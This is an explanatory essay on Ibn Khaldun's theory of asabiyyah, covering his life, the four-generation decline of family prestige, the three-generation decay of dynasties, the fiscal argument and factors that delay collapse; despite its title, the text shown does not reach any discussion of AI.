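# Ibn Khaldun's theory that ruling groups lose cohesion over generations, and whether it could apply to AI

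## Who was Ibn Khaldun, and what did he mean by asabiyyah?

Ibn Khaldun (1332–1406) was a North African judge, diplomat and historian, born in Tunis. In the *Muqaddimah*, which he drafted in 1377, he set out a general theory of how dynasties rise and fall. He argued that a dynasty is founded by a group whose members will fight and die for one another, and he called this solidarity *asabiyyah*. In his view, such groups form most readily in harsh country beyond the reach of any state, and ruling then wears their solidarity away.

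### His life and his book

Ibn Khaldun's family came from Yemen by way of Andalusia, the Muslim-ruled part of Spain, where it had held high office in Seville. *Ibn Khaldun and the Arab Origins of the Sociology of Civilisation* (Verza, 2021) dates the family's departure to 1228, twenty years before the Christian conquest of the city. Ibn Khaldun trained as a jurist and also studied mathematics, logic and philosophy. Plague reached Tunis in 1348, when he was about sixteen, and killed both his parents and most of his teachers. He later wrote that it had changed the whole inhabited world, and that someone should therefore systematically record the world's new condition.

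The Almohad empire, which had once united Morocco, Tunisia and Muslim Spain, had by then broken up. Rival Berber dynasties ruled its former lands in North Africa: the Hafsids in Tunis, the Zayyanids in Tlemcen and the Marinids in Fez. Ibn Khaldun worked for all three. In his first post, at about twenty, he wrote the formula of praise to God on official documents in Tunis. He thought the work beneath him and left for Fez, where he joined a plot to free a captive prince and spent almost two years in prison.

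In *Ibn Khaldun*, the sociologist Alatas (2013) traces what followed. The sultan who had jailed Ibn Khaldun died in 1358, and a vizier released him and governed in the name of an infant heir. A pretender called Mansur ousted the vizier, and Ibn Khaldun went over to Mansur. Then another claimant, Abu Salim, asked for his help, so he changed sides again and became secretary to the new sultan in 1359. Abu Salim died within about three years. Ibn Khaldun moved on to Granada, which sent him as envoy to the king of Castile, and then to Béjaïa, on the Algerian coast, as chamberlain, the official who managed the state for its ruler. He also recruited tribes for the sultan of Tlemcen, and later against him.

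This last kind of work probably taught him more than the court offices did. Alatas credits it with much of Ibn Khaldun's insight into tribal loyalty. In North Africa he saw rulers fall, but not their dynasties. The Marinids outlived him by about sixty years and the Hafsids by more than a century and a half. For North African dynasties that had both risen and fallen, he had to go back to the Almoravids, whom the Sanhaja Berbers brought to power in the eleventh century, and the Almohads, whom the Masmuda Berbers brought to power in the twelfth.

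In 1375 the sultan of Tlemcen sent Ibn Khaldun on another mission to the tribes, and he asked his hosts there to let him stay. He lived for nearly four years in their fort, Qal'at Ibn Salama in western Algeria, and wrote the first draft of the *Muqaddimah* there in five months, far from any library. The *Muqaddimah*, which means "introduction", is the first volume of his seven-volume history of the Arabs, the Berbers and their neighbours, the *Kitab al-Ibar* or *Book of Lessons*.

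Ibn Khaldun wrote the *Muqaddimah* to give historians a way of testing reports. He complained that earlier chroniclers copied stories without asking whether the events could have happened. Several of them put the army of Moses at 600,000 men or more. Ibn Khaldun replied that an army of that size could not march or fight as a unit, and that Jacob's descendants could not have multiplied so far in the few generations between him and Moses. Such checks require general knowledge of how societies work, which he tried to supply in the *Muqaddimah*.

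He kept revising the book in Cairo, where he settled after reaching Egypt in 1382. That year, one line of Mamluks, the soldiers who ruled Egypt, displaced another. Sultans there appointed him judge six times. In 1401 he met the conqueror Tamerlane outside the walls of Damascus, and he died in Cairo in March 1406. Ottoman historians used his work widely, according to Verza, but he founded no school, and European scholars took up his work only in the nineteenth century.

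### A bond of kinship and shared life

Ibn Khaldun starts with kinship. People feel shame when someone wrongs or attacks a relative, he writes, and they want to put themselves between the relative and the danger. Close kin feel this without prompting, but the feeling fades with distance and disappears once only genealogists can trace the common descent. He concludes that a pedigree is "something imaginary and devoid of reality", useful only for the close contact that normally goes with it.

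Elsewhere he says the bond really comes from companionship, long familiarity, growing up together, having the same wet nurse, and sharing the other circumstances of life and death. Anything else that produces such closeness has the same effect, so clients can share the bond too. Clients are outsiders (freed slaves or hired followers) attached to a tribe or ruler by service rather than descent. His favourite example is the Barmecides, a family said to have kept Persian fire temples before it entered the service of the Abbasid caliphs in Baghdad. He insists that the family's later standing came entirely from that service, not from its Persian ancestry.

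A client's tie to a tribe is stronger if he joins before it has any power. Early clients are hard to tell from kinsmen, and after a while people assume that they are kinsmen. Once the patron is a king, rank separates him from his followers and everybody remembers when the newcomers arrived, so their tie is weaker. Even a client who belongs to the group cannot lead it, because leadership stays in a line whose superiority the group has long accepted.

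Franz Rosenthal, whose complete English translation appeared in 1958, renders asabiyyah as "group feeling". That phrase conveys affection and loyalty but misses the ambition, which the Tunisian historian Mohammed Talbi included in his definition. For him asabiyyah is the force that holds a group together, the group's awareness of itself and its aspirations, and also a tension that "impels it ineluctably to seek power through conquest". Ibn Khaldun does call power over others the goal of asabiyyah, but "ineluctably" goes too far, because he also describes tribes that settle under a strong dynasty, accept a share of its revenue and give up hoping for more. "Cohesion" is a fair plain word for asabiyyah, provided it includes a readiness to press claims as well as to defend one another.

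Verza (2019) interprets asabiyyah still more broadly in *The Senility of Group Solidarity and Contemporary Multiculturalism*, arguing that kinship is the bond only in the simplest groups, while shared political and legal values bind larger ones. This is a modern extension of the *Muqaddimah*, in which large groups hold together through conquest, clientage and religion, usually with a body of kin at the centre. Scholars still disagree over how far the idea can be applied outside that setting.

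### Why desert life breeds it

Ibn Khaldun sorts peoples by how they make a living. His "desert life" is broader than the English phrase suggests, and includes villagers who grow grain and shepherds who stay near good pasture, as well as the camel nomads who go deepest into the sands and live hardest. All of them produce the necessities and little else. "Sedentary culture" is the life of cities, with specialised crafts, commerce, fine cooking, silk and tall houses. Desert life comes first, and desert people hope to end up in the city. He says that most of the inhabitants of any town have their origins in the surrounding country.

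City dwellers rely on walls, a garrison and a governor for their defence, while a desert camp relies on a respected elder to settle quarrels and on its own armed young men to keep watch and fight. Ibn Khaldun argued that these men can defend the camp only if they have close ties to one another, because a man without kin beside him will flee a battle to save himself. His argument is partly about selection, since loosely bound groups do not survive in the desert and close-knit ones do. Hardship also discourages strangers from joining, and everyone knows who belongs. Arabs who moved to the fertile parts of Syria and Iraq mixed with their neighbours, began to name themselves after their districts, and eventually lost both their lineages and the asabiyyah that came with them.

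Ibn Khaldun tends not to separate solidarity from personal toughness, by which he means courage, self-reliance and being used to going without. City life damages toughness in a separate way, through laws backed by punishment, which humiliate people who cannot hit back and train them from childhood to be docile. The two qualities are worth distinguishing because brave men may distrust one another and a loyal clan may be timid, so a dynasty could in principle lose either quality and keep the other.

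Ibn Khaldun writes that people are shaped by what they grow accustomed to, not by the temperament they were born with. A people can therefore lose its asabiyyah and, under the right conditions, develop it again. He reads the story of the Israelites this way. Bondage in Egypt had left them too meek to invade Syria when Moses told them to. The forty years in the desert allowed that generation to die out and another to grow up with its own asabiyyah.

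### From tribe to dynasty

Ibn Khaldun argues that people who live together need somebody to stop them attacking each other. In a tribe this is the chief, whom the others follow by consent. Royal authority (*mulk*), by contrast, is the power to rule by force. A chief who already commands obedience will take that power if he can, because ruling brings every worldly pleasure. To do so, he needs the strongest following in his own tribe. A tribe contains many families, each with its own asabiyyah, and one of these must be stronger than all the rest combined or the tribe will split. Ibn Khaldun compares this to the physics of his day, in which elements form a compound only if one of them predominates.

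The united tribe then attacks its neighbours. If the two sides are evenly matched, each keeps its own territory. If one wins, it absorbs the loser, grows stronger and seeks more power. It may continue until it is as strong as the reigning dynasty. What happens next depends largely on the dynasty's condition. If the dynasty can no longer repel a serious challenger, a final condition Ibn Khaldun calls senility, the tribe takes its place. If the dynasty is still vigorous, it may instead enlist the tribe, which gains a lesser authority within the state, as the Turks did under the Abbasids.

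A successful founder brings to power a ruling group much larger than his own family, made up of his kin, tribesmen and early followers. The size of this group determines the size of the realm, because its men have to garrison what they conquer. Expansion stops when there are no more men to send to the frontier.

The theory risks being circular. If the winner is by definition the side with more asabiyyah, the theory can only explain victories after the fact. Ibn Khaldun does give some signs that an observer could look for beforehand, such as hard living and close kinship. The most concrete sign is whether a tribe pays tribute. He argues that a tribe that does has already accepted humiliation as better than death, and that nobody should expect it ever to win royal authority.

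### What religion adds

Ibn Khaldun argues that desert life makes it hard to found a state. Men are loyal to their own clans, but each wants to lead and will scarcely give way even to a father or an elder brother. He therefore holds that the Bedouins can win royal authority only with the help of some "religious colouring" from a prophet or a saint. Shared belief reduces the jealousy among them and unites them behind one goal, for which they are willing to die.

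Ibn Khaldun's main example is early Islam. He says about 30,000 Muslims fought in each of two battles of the 630s, against 120,000 Persians at al-Qadisiyah and 400,000 Byzantines at the Yarmuk. He took these figures from older chronicles, and the 400,000 looks much like the inflated count of Moses's army that he refused to believe. His argument doesn't depend on that figure, so long as the losing armies were larger and less united. Religion also changed the effect of law. The first Muslims obeyed out of conviction, he says, so the restraint came from within and did not weaken their courage.

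Ibn Khaldun argues that a religious movement cannot succeed without asabiyyah. Even prophets, he points out, relied on the protection of their own people. Reformers who rebel against a ruler without a tribe to support them usually get killed. He has little sympathy for them, and says the mad ones need treatment, the troublemakers should be beaten or executed, and the rest should be ridiculed. Early in the fourteenth century, for example, a man called al-Abbas raised a following among the Ghumarah, a Berber people of northern Morocco, and took the town of Badis by force, but he died forty days after he began. When faith weakens in a dynasty that started with both religion and tribal support, only its asabiyyah is left, and groups it once defeated with religion's help may then be strong enough to overthrow it. Alatas's summary of North African history also puts tribal support before religion,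 since the dynasties there relied on tribal troops and sometimes on a religious reform movement as well.

Ibn Khaldun's central claim is that winning power causes a group to lose the solidarity that won it. Danger, scarcity and a shared claim to glory hold a dynasty's founders together, and victory removes all three. The founders move into the palaces of the people they have beaten and adopt their habits. Royal authority by its nature, he writes, leads one man to claim the glory for himself and inclines everyone around him to luxury and quiet. He regards this decline as a natural process that is usually complete within three generations and that no ruling group can escape for good.

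## How does a ruling group lose its cohesion in three or four generations?

In the *Muqaddimah*, Ibn Khaldun gives two counts of generations, which readers often confuse. In the chapter on tribal life, he says that the prestige of a single leading family lasts four generations at best. In the chapter on dynasties, he says that a whole ruling group wears out in three generations of forty years, or 120 years. He says the family falls because each heir understands less than his father did about how the family earned its position. The ruling group, in his account, loses its cohesion mainly because victory changes how its members live and what they have to fight for.

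### A family's prestige over four generations

Prestige, for Ibn Khaldun, is a leading family's standing among people who share its asabiyyah. He calls it an "accident", the Aristotelian term for a property that something can gain or lose while remaining the same thing. He argues that everything made of the four elements comes into being and decays, as do human sciences and crafts, so prestige must too. He adds that every noble family was once obscure, and that only the Prophet Muhammad had an unbroken line of noble ancestors back to Adam. At best, this establishes that a family's prestige will end some day. Ibn Khaldun arrives at four generations by describing the characters of four successive heads of a family.

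The builder won the family's position himself, so he knows what it took and keeps up the qualities that earned it. His son learned those qualities from him in person, but Ibn Khaldun ranks the son a little lower, as he would rank someone who has studied something below someone who has done it. The grandson can only imitate and rely on tradition. Ibn Khaldun ranks him lower still, just as in Islamic law a jurist who follows earlier rulings ranks below one who reasons for himself. Alatas notes that Ibn Khaldun also scorned imitators among historians, calling the later chroniclers dull-witted and stupid.

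The great-grandson, whom Ibn Khaldun calls the destroyer, has seen people defer to his family all his life and assumes they do so because of his birth. People obeyed his ancestors because those men were humble with them and respected their feelings, but he despises both habits. He thinks himself above the kinsmen he depends on and keeps away from them. They despise him in return, rebel, and hand the leadership to a related branch of the family once they are satisfied with the new leader's character.

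The heirs gradually lose the knowledge that the group's obedience depends on how its leader behaves. The builder learned this from experience, and his son learned it from him. The grandson knows only what his father used to do, and the great-grandson knows only that people bow to him. Ibn Khaldun allows that some families collapse sooner and that others last into a fifth or sixth generation. He applies the rule to kings, tribal chiefs, military commanders and the leading families of towns. When one family falls, another of the same descent rises, so the group can survive.

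His evidence for the number of generations is poor. He quotes a saying in which Muhammad calls Joseph the noble son of a noble father, grandfather and great-grandfather, and the verse in Exodus in which God punishes the sins of the fathers down to the third and fourth generations. *Les Prolégomènes*, William de Slane's nineteenth-century French translation of the full text, also includes a story that the abridged English edition omits. The Persian king Khosrow asked his Arab vassal Numan what made one tribe nobler than another. Numan answered that a tribe was noble if a father, son and grandson had led it in turn, and that its nobility was complete if the great-grandson then succeeded them. The king made enquiries and found four families that qualified.

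De Slane notes in a footnote that Ibn Khaldun used the same Arabic word for a peak and for an end, and that this sometimes undermines his reasoning. The story of Numan is a clear case, because the fourth generation completes the family's honour. Joseph is also the fourth in his line and the most honoured, so he is an odd example of a destroyer. The verse from Exodus concerns punishment, not how long prestige lasts. The remaining evidence is the four character sketches, which describe a believable kind of forgetting but don't explain why it should take three handovers rather than two or six. Ibn Khaldun does not follow any actual family from builder to destroyer in this chapter.

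### The ruling group over three generations

When he discusses dynasties, Ibn Khaldun treats a generation as a whole cohort of people, who may live under several rulers, as the Marinids' supporters did while he worked at Fez. The founding generation is used to hardship and to sharing its glory. Its members are brave and rapacious, and other people fear them and submit.

Their children move from hardship to plenty, and from sharing the glory to seeing one man claim it. They get used to obeying, and their asabiyyah weakens. Some of it remains because they knew the founders and saw them fight. Ibn Khaldun says they either hope the old conditions will return or imagine that nothing has changed.

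The third generation has forgotten desert life as if it had never existed. Its members depend on the dynasty to defend them and no longer press their claims. They still wear the emblems and ride well, which misleads onlookers, but they cannot repel an attack. The ruler has to bring in other, braver men, who support the dynasty for a while.

Personal contact with the founders matters in both accounts, which may be why people merge them. Ibn Khaldun himself connects them, writing that ancestral prestige ends in the fourth generation because a dynasty is worn out after three. But the two accounts are hard to reconcile. In the account of the family, the great-grandson's followers still have enough asabiyyah to depose him and choose somebody better, while in the account of the dynasty, the group's asabiyyah vanished a generation earlier, so nobody should be left to depose him.

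One could reconcile the two by limiting each to a different setting. A tribe that still lives in the desert could keep replacing failed chiefs indefinitely, because desert life keeps renewing its cohesion, while a tribe that has conquered an empire would lose that ability. This reading fits much of what Ibn Khaldun says elsewhere, but he does not offer it himself, and he explicitly applies the four-generation rule to rulers with royal authority.

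### How the ruler shuts out his own people

In Ibn Khaldun's account, the ruling group's decay starts with the leader it has put in power. A leader whom everyone obeys becomes too proud to share control, and Ibn Khaldun regards such pride as part of animal nature. He also sees a practical need for one-man rule, because several people in charge might disagree and bring everything down. The leader therefore keeps as much authority as he can and leaves the other families none. The first ruler may do this, or it may not happen until the second or third if the other families are strong enough to resist, but Ibn Khaldun thinks no dynasty avoids it.

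The ruler's kinsmen and tribesmen lose their reason to take risks. While they shared the glory, they all made the same effort and would rather die than give it up. Now that the ruler treats them harshly, keeps them in check and takes property for himself, they lose heart, stop caring about fame and settle into servitude. He still needs their help to defend what he has, which is now more than ever.

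The founders' children have only ever known a life on allowances. Ibn Khaldun says they regard this money only as payment for military service, and he remarks that a man will rarely hire himself out to be killed. The son receives the same money his father did, but as an employee rather than as a partner in the conquest. He therefore has less at stake in the dynasty's survival, even if he is as strong and brave as his father and loves his relatives as much.

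Exclusion also tends to lead to more exclusion. The men the ruler has pushed aside share his descent and his claim to rule, so he treats them as enemies, and in time they become enemies. To keep them down, he recruits clients from outside his kin and makes them viziers, generals and tax collectors. His own people hate him for it and wait for his luck to turn, which gives him more reason to rely on outsiders. But clients recruited this late are only loosely tied to him, so they are weaker supporters than the kinsmen they replace.

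Ibn Khaldun's example is the early caliphate. The Umayyads, the first dynasty of caliphs, relied on Arab commanders and governors such as al-Hajjaj. The Abbasids, who overthrew them in 750, also employed Arabs at first. Later they kept Arabs out of high office and gave the vizierate to non-Arabs such as the Barmecides. He writes that power had passed to people other than those who first won it.

### Luxury and the shrinking army

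Conquerors have to learn luxury. According to a story that Ibn Khaldun repeats, the first Arabs in Persia mistook a pillow for a bundle of rags and put the king's camphor in their dough, thinking it was salt. They kept the Persians' servants and craftsmen, who taught them better. When the caliph al-Ma'mun married in the ninth century, the bride's father threw the leading guests balls of musk, each wrapped in a deed to a farm or estate. The cooks burned some 150,000 mule-loads of firewood in one night, after mules had spent a year bringing it in. The chroniclers may have exaggerated the amount of firewood, but the conquerors of the 630s would not have known how to arrange such a wedding.

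Ibn Khaldun says each generation wants to surpass the one before. Members of the ruling group begin to spend more than their allowances. The poorer ones are ruined, and the extravagant ones squander what they have. When the ruler asks them to help pay for a war, they cannot, so he punishes them and confiscates their property for himself, his children or his favourites. That leaves them too poor to manage their own affairs, and their poverty weakens the ruler too.

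Ibn Khaldun describes a second way that luxury leads to weakness. The ruler eventually has to raise allowances so that his people can live as they now expect to. But tax revenue is more or less fixed, and new customs duties can increase it only up to a limit. If each soldier costs more and the total stays the same, the ruler must keep fewer soldiers. Ibn Khaldun gives no figures, so the ones below are invented. Revenue is fixed at 1,000,000 coins a year, all of it spent on soldiers, and pay rises by a quarter in each generation.

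| Generation | Pay per soldier | Soldiers the revenue can support |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 100 | 10,000 |
| Second | 125 | 8,000 |
| Third | 156.25 | 6,400 |
| Fourth | 195.31 | 5,120 |

The size of the army is revenue divided by pay, so every pay rise of a quarter cuts it by a fifth, and three rises cut it nearly in half. A new duty that permanently raised revenue by a tenth would lift the third generation's army from 6,400 to 7,040, offsetting less than half of one pay rise. If a neighbouring tribe could field 7,500 men of equal quality, the founders and their children would outnumber it, but it would outnumber the grandchildren, with or without the new duty. Ibn Khaldun says allowances rise a third and a fourth time, until the army is as small as it can be and neighbours or subject tribes feel bold enough to attack.

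Nobody in this example has become less brave or less loyal, and the fiscal argument would apply to any army that was expensive enough, however brave and loyal its soldiers. It therefore differs in kind from the rest of the theory, although Ibn Khaldun thought the two belonged together. In a later passage that the Schumacher Center for a New Economics reproduces, he says royal authority rests on two foundations. One is might and group feeling, expressed in soldiers, and the other is the money that supports those soldiers.

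Writers before Ibn Khaldun had already linked soldiers to money. Alatas quotes a saying that Ibn Khaldun took from them, and that they attributed to the Persian king Anushirwan (Khosrow), that the army depends on money, money on taxes, taxes on cultivation, and cultivation on justice. Ibn Khaldun thought such sayings lacked proof and detail. His own argument adds that even a just king with thriving farms could run short of money for his army, because each soldier keeps getting more expensive.

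The weak point in this argument is the assumption that revenue is fixed. A dynasty that conquers new provinces, or whose trade grows, can pay its soldiers more, at least until the growth stops. Ibn Khaldun also has to explain why rulers give in to demands for higher pay. He says only that the ruler must relieve his people's difficulties, but the group's exclusion is a better explanation. Men may accept low pay while they are fighting for a share of the conquest, but once they lose that share, little except pay keeps them in the ranks. If so, a ruler who takes all the glory also raises his wage bill, though Ibn Khaldun does not make this connection.

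Children raised in their parents' luxury regard fine food and good mounts as necessities, and compete for something better. Ibn Khaldun adds that luxury also corrupts character directly, because people who live in it pick up bad habits and lose the good qualities that showed they were fit to rule. He promises to return to this point when he discusses city life.

### Rest, and the end of effort

A people wins royal authority by wanting it and fighting for it. Once it has won, Ibn Khaldun writes, "all efforts cease". He quotes a couplet, preserved in *Les Prolégomènes*, in which a lover marvels at how hard fate worked to keep him from his beloved, and that it stopped once they were together. The conquerors give up the tiresome work they did while hoping for power, and instead build castles, install running water, plant gardens and enjoy themselves.

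The founders are the first to slacken. They remember what they fought for, but they stop striving because they have it. Their descendants have even less to strive for, since they were born with what the founders won and know of the struggle only from stories. Ibn Khaldun never separates the founders' success from their heirs' ignorance as causes of fading motivation, but the two call for different remedies. The founders need a new goal, while better teaching might help the heirs.

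Ibn Khaldun thinks rest also changes people's characters, as any settled habit does. Gazelles, wild buffaloes and donkeys that come to live among humans lose their vigour, and even their gait and coats change. The descendants of desert fighters similarly lose their fathers' energy, their habit of raiding and their ability to find their way across empty country. Before long they differ from ordinary townspeople only in their emblems and their skill with weapons, and in the end they depend on some other army for protection.

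Ibn Khaldun uses upbringing to link this loss of toughness to the loss of solidarity. Children raised in comfort, he says, grow up too proud to look after themselves, and they also disdain everything else that asabiyyah requires. He doesn't list these other requirements, but from his description of the desert camp, they presumably include standing guard, answering relatives' calls for help and fighting when someone wrongs them. People with servants and a garrison can neglect these duties for years without suffering for it, so they lose the habit of relying on one another.

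Ibn Khaldun thinks that children's surroundings form their character through custom, so his theory does not require softness to be inherited. But if surroundings were all that mattered, a founder's son who grew up in a palace should be as soft as his own grandson. Ibn Khaldun explains the gradual decline by adding the example set by older generations. The second generation keeps many of the old virtues because it has seen them in action, while the third can only imitate people who were themselves imitating.

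Ibn Khaldun evidently thought that comfort and subjection could each destroy a group's cohesion without the other, since he describes a case of each elsewhere in the *Muqaddimah*. A tribe that settles for a share of a strong dynasty's revenue grows comfortable without ever ruling, and over the next generations it loses its asabiyyah altogether. The Israelites in Egypt lost theirs through subjection, without any luxury. A ruling group suffers both at once, because its ruler subdues it while paying for its comforts. This may be why Ibn Khaldun expected the decline to be so regular.

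### Five stages, and a misleading peak

Ibn Khaldun also divides the life of a dynasty into five stages, according to how the ruler behaves. In the first, the ruler seizes power and sets an example to his people, claiming nothing for himself alone. In the second, he takes control of his people, gathers clients and reserves all authority for his own household. Ibn Khaldun considers this harder than the original conquest, because the founders had the support of all their kinsmen against outsiders, while this ruler has to fight his own kinsmen with only a few outsiders to help him.

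The third stage is one of leisure. The ruler organises the taxes, puts up great buildings, rewards his followers and pays his troops fairly every month. Their splendour on parade impresses friendly states and frightens hostile ones. This is the last stage in which a ruler has full authority. In the fourth stage, the ruler is content with what he has inherited, keeps the peace with other kings and copies his predecessors in everything, because he fears that departing from tradition would ruin him. In the fifth, the dynasty grows senile. The ruler squanders the treasury on his pleasures and his inner circle, gives the most important posts to unqualified favourites and turns on the leading clients whom his predecessors had promoted. He spends his soldiers' pay and refuses to see them, and many leave.

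The last two of the five stages closely resemble the grandson and great-grandson in the account of family prestige, because in both accounts an imitator is followed by a destroyer. However, Ibn Khaldun does not assign the stages to particular generations, and five stages do not correspond evenly to three generations.

The stages also help explain why contemporaries might miss the decline. A dynasty looks strongest in the third stage, after the ruler has already broken the solidarity of his own people. Ibn Khaldun says in a separate section that luxury at first adds to a dynasty's strength, because a prosperous tribe has many children and attracts many clients. He says the Arabs numbered about 150,000 in the time of the Prophet and the early caliphs, but the caliph al-Mu'tasim reportedly besieged the Byzantine city of Amorium in the ninth century with 900,000 men. Ibn Khaldun finds that number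 credible, although he doubts the reported size of Moses's army.

The point doesn't depend on the figure. While the founders and their children are alive, the extra clients have a solid core to support. Ibn Khaldun compares the clients who remain after that to branches that cannot live without their roots, because they never had any authority of their own. This also reduces the conflict with his fiscal argument, in which the army shrinks. The army can grow while conquests and revenue are growing, then shrink once revenue levels off but pay keeps rising. During the growth, a dynasty could gain soldiers while losing cohesion, so judging it by the size of its army would be misleading.

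### Where the forty years come from

The figure of 120 years for a dynasty matches what physicians and astrologers of the time considered the natural human life span, though Ibn Khaldun notes that Muslims in fact lived for sixty or seventy years. He says that a dynasty, like a person, grows up, stagnates and declines. He gets 120 by multiplying three generations by forty years each, so the match holds only if a generation lasts forty years.

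Ibn Khaldun takes his figure of forty years for a generation largely from the scriptural story of the Israelites in the desert. In *Les Prolégomènes*, he also cites a verse of the Qur'an about a man who reaches maturity and the age of forty. From these he concludes that forty years is the average life of an individual, the time a person takes to mature, and the length of a generation. These are three different quantities, since people usually have children well before forty and, by his own account, usually live well beyond it.

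The example of the desert creates another problem for Ibn Khaldun. When he first discusses it, in the chapter on tribal life, he calls forty years the shortest time in which one generation can disappear and another arise. Three generations would then need at least 120 years. But in the chapter on dynasties he argues that dynasties rarely last longer than 120 years, which requires forty years to usually be the upper limit for a generation.

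He also gives a different figure for the length of a generation. At the end of the section on life spans, in the full French text, he tells readers checking a pedigree to allow three ancestors for every hundred years, and to suspect that somebody has added or dropped a name if the list doesn't match. That makes a generation about thirty-three years, so 120 years would hold 3.6 generations. Three generations would last a hundred years, which happens to agree with the popular saying he quotes, that a dynasty lives for a century. He also doesn't say when the count begins. A founder who took power at forty and died at sixty-five would rule for only twenty-five years, so the first generation in power should be shorter than the others.

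It is hard to tell how strictly Ibn Khaldun meant this. He writes that when a dynasty's time is up, nobody can delay or hasten its end by an hour, but just before that he says a senile dynasty may survive if no one attacks it. Mohammad, in *Ibn Khaldun's Theory of Social Change*, supports a looser reading, in which historical processes follow a regular pattern that is less rigid than any in nature. On that reading, a dynasty can defend itself for roughly 120 years, and the date of its fall also depends on its enemies. This reading is more useful because it separates a dynasty's internal weakness from its luck in having no strong neighbours.

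Ibn Khaldun's comparison of a dynasty to a living body is weaker than the explanations he gives with it. A man grows old however he lives, but by Ibn Khaldun's account a dynasty declines because its ruler shuts people out, its costs rise and its members get used to ease. None of these causes has to take three generations. A proud first ruler could exclude his companions within a few years. How fast the army shrank would depend on how fast pay rose. In the invented example, if pay rose by a tenth in each generation instead of a quarter, the army would take more than seven generations to halve.

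### Which causes need births and deaths?

Ibn Khaldun describes the decline in generations, but only some of the causes he gives depend on one generation replacing another. The decline of family prestige depends on it entirely. The man who builds the family's prestige never forgets what he did to gain his position, so the decline begins only when someone who did not build it takes his place. Each succession also puts the new head of the family one step further from the builder's experience. On this argument, a builder who lived for 120 years would still be leading well at the end of his life.

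Ibn Khaldun says the first ruler can exclude the men who fought beside him from power, so exclusion doesn't require the founding generation to die. Their deaths make it harder to undo, because people who once shared power may hope to recover it, a hope that people who never had power don't share. Effort can end even sooner, since founders can stop striving as soon as they have won.

The fiscal argument requires only that expectations rise faster than revenue for some years. Ibn Khaldun expects each generation to want more than its parents had, and children who start from a higher standard of living probably do make expectations rise faster. But adults can also acquire expensive tastes, and a ruler who raised the same soldiers' pay every decade would run out of money in the same way.

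Softening seems to happen partly within a lifetime and partly between generations. Ibn Khaldun says that people who get used to rest adopt it as a trait of character, which should apply to adults too. But he also says that the founding generation keeps its desert toughness, even though its members live in palaces for the rest of their lives. He seems to have believed that habits formed early in life mostly withstand later comfort, and that comfort does most of its damage to children who never had to form those habits.

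If the founders of a dynasty never died, nobody would have to learn of the founding at second hand, and the complete forgetting that Ibn Khaldun describes in the third generation could not happen in the same way. But the ruler could still shut out his companions, their pay could still outgrow the revenue, and all of them could still lose interest in a goal they had already reached.

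## What did Ibn Khaldun think could delay the decay?

Ibn Khaldun says nothing can cure a senile dynasty. A clear-sighted ruler may notice the decline and blame his predecessors' negligence, but custom stops him from reversing it. If he gave up silk and gold and mixed with ordinary people, they would think him mad. He would also be in danger, because by then his subjects respect the dynasty for its pomp rather than its asabiyyah, and without the pomp they would grow bold. But *The Muqaddimah* describes several conditions under which a dynasty can last far longer than 120 years. In some, the rulers survive without asabiyyah, and in others they lose it more slowly or find new people who still have it.

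### Obedience as a habit

A new dynasty has to force people to submit, because they are not used to its rule. Once one family has held power for many generations, nobody remembers how its rule began, and obedience becomes an article of faith. People will then fight for the ruler as they would for their religion, so clients and hired soldiers are enough to keep him in power. Most people would oppose anyone who thought of rebelling. Ibn Khaldun says that a dynasty in this condition is often safer from rebels than it was before.

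Forgetting how the ruling family won power therefore weakens its heirs, who lose the qualities that won it, but it also helps them keep power, because subjects who forget stop imagining that anyone else could rule.

A royal family's prestige can also help a relative who leaves. If he quarrels with the ruler and flees to a distant province, the people there may make him their ruler without asking for a share of power. Idris, who founded a state in Morocco after breaking with the Abbasids, relied on Berber supporters of this kind.

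Ibn Khaldun's main example is the Abbasid caliphate. He says that the Arabs' asabiyyah had gone by the reigns of al-Mu'tasim and his son al-Wathiq, which ended in 847. Habit preserved the caliphs' title for more than four centuries after that, until the Mongols killed the last caliph in Baghdad in 1258. Habit did much less to preserve their power, and for much of that time they controlled little beyond the city and took orders first from the Daylam, a people from the mountains south of the Caspian, and then from the Seljuk Turks. Ibn Khaldun compares such a dynasty to a body that slowly loses its heat for lack of food.

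The habit of obedience also offers little protection against people who never acquired it. When the Umayyad caliphate in Spain broke up, local princes divided the country and took royal titles. They could do so safely because Spain no longer had tribes that might oppose them. Then the Almoravids, whose Lamtuna tribesmen had strong asabiyyah, crossed from Africa and removed them all.

### Weak rivals and a large following

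Ibn Khaldun thought that the same dynasty would be safer in some countries than in others. The Berber tribes of North Africa rebelled and abandoned Islam many times after the Arab conquest, and whenever the Arabs destroyed one tribe, another took its place. But in Syria and Iraq, the conquerors had to defeat only Byzantine and Persian garrisons, because the rest of the population was a mixture of townspeople who could not resist. He thought the Egypt of his own day was even safer. It had "a sultan and subjects", he wrote, and hardly any tribes, so its rulers needed little asabiyyah.

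A dynasty in such a country survives because its rivals are weak, and so does a senile dynasty that nobody happens to attack. A dynasty's asabiyyah therefore seems to matter mainly relative to that of its rivals. A dynasty whose neighbours were all equally senile might last a long time.

Ibn Khaldun also thought a large founding group could delay the decay. He says that 110,000 men joined Muhammad's last expedition, to Tabuk in northern Arabia, and that the Arab empire outlasted every other Muslim dynasty because it began with so many. Numbers strengthen asabiyyah, but he says the "real reason" larger groups last longer is that a dynasty collapses from its borders inward. A large group conquers more provinces, and each one takes time to break away.

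Ibn Khaldun says the Arab empire lasted until after the tenth century, but he gets that figure by counting the Abbasids in Baghdad together with their rivals, the Umayyads in Spain, whom he treats elsewhere as a separate dynasty. He also admits that size is little protection if the enemy takes the capital. The Persian empire dissolved when the Muslims captured Ctesiphon, even though its king still held the outer provinces. The Byzantines lost Syria but kept Constantinople, and their state survived.

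A shrinking dynasty may also reorganise. The *Excerpt from the Muqaddimah*, a short selection from Rosenthal's translation, describes rulers who adjust their army, taxes and offices to a smaller territory and try to return to the founders' standards. This restores order until the dynasty loses more land and a later ruler has to reorganise again. This account is hard to reconcile with the claim that custom prevents reform, unless losing a province frees a ruler to make changes his court would otherwise resist.

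### Relatives who stayed away from court

When a people wins royal authority, there isn't room for all of them in the government. Some families take the high offices and sink into luxury. Others live far from the court, share the rulers' prestige through common descent, and stay tough. When the families in power are exhausted, one of these branches can replace them, and it meets little opposition because everyone already accepts the people's superiority. The new rulers then decline in the same way, and another branch takes over. Ibn Khaldun says this can continue until the whole people has lost its asabiyyah or has no branches left.

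The limit of three generations then applies to each branch of a people rather than to the whole people. A people with five branches that each ruled for 120 years would rule for 600. His examples are not very persuasive, though. He says that the Sasanians followed the Kayanids in Persia, but the Kayanids are kings of legend. He also says that power passed from the Greeks to the Romans, as if they had been one people.

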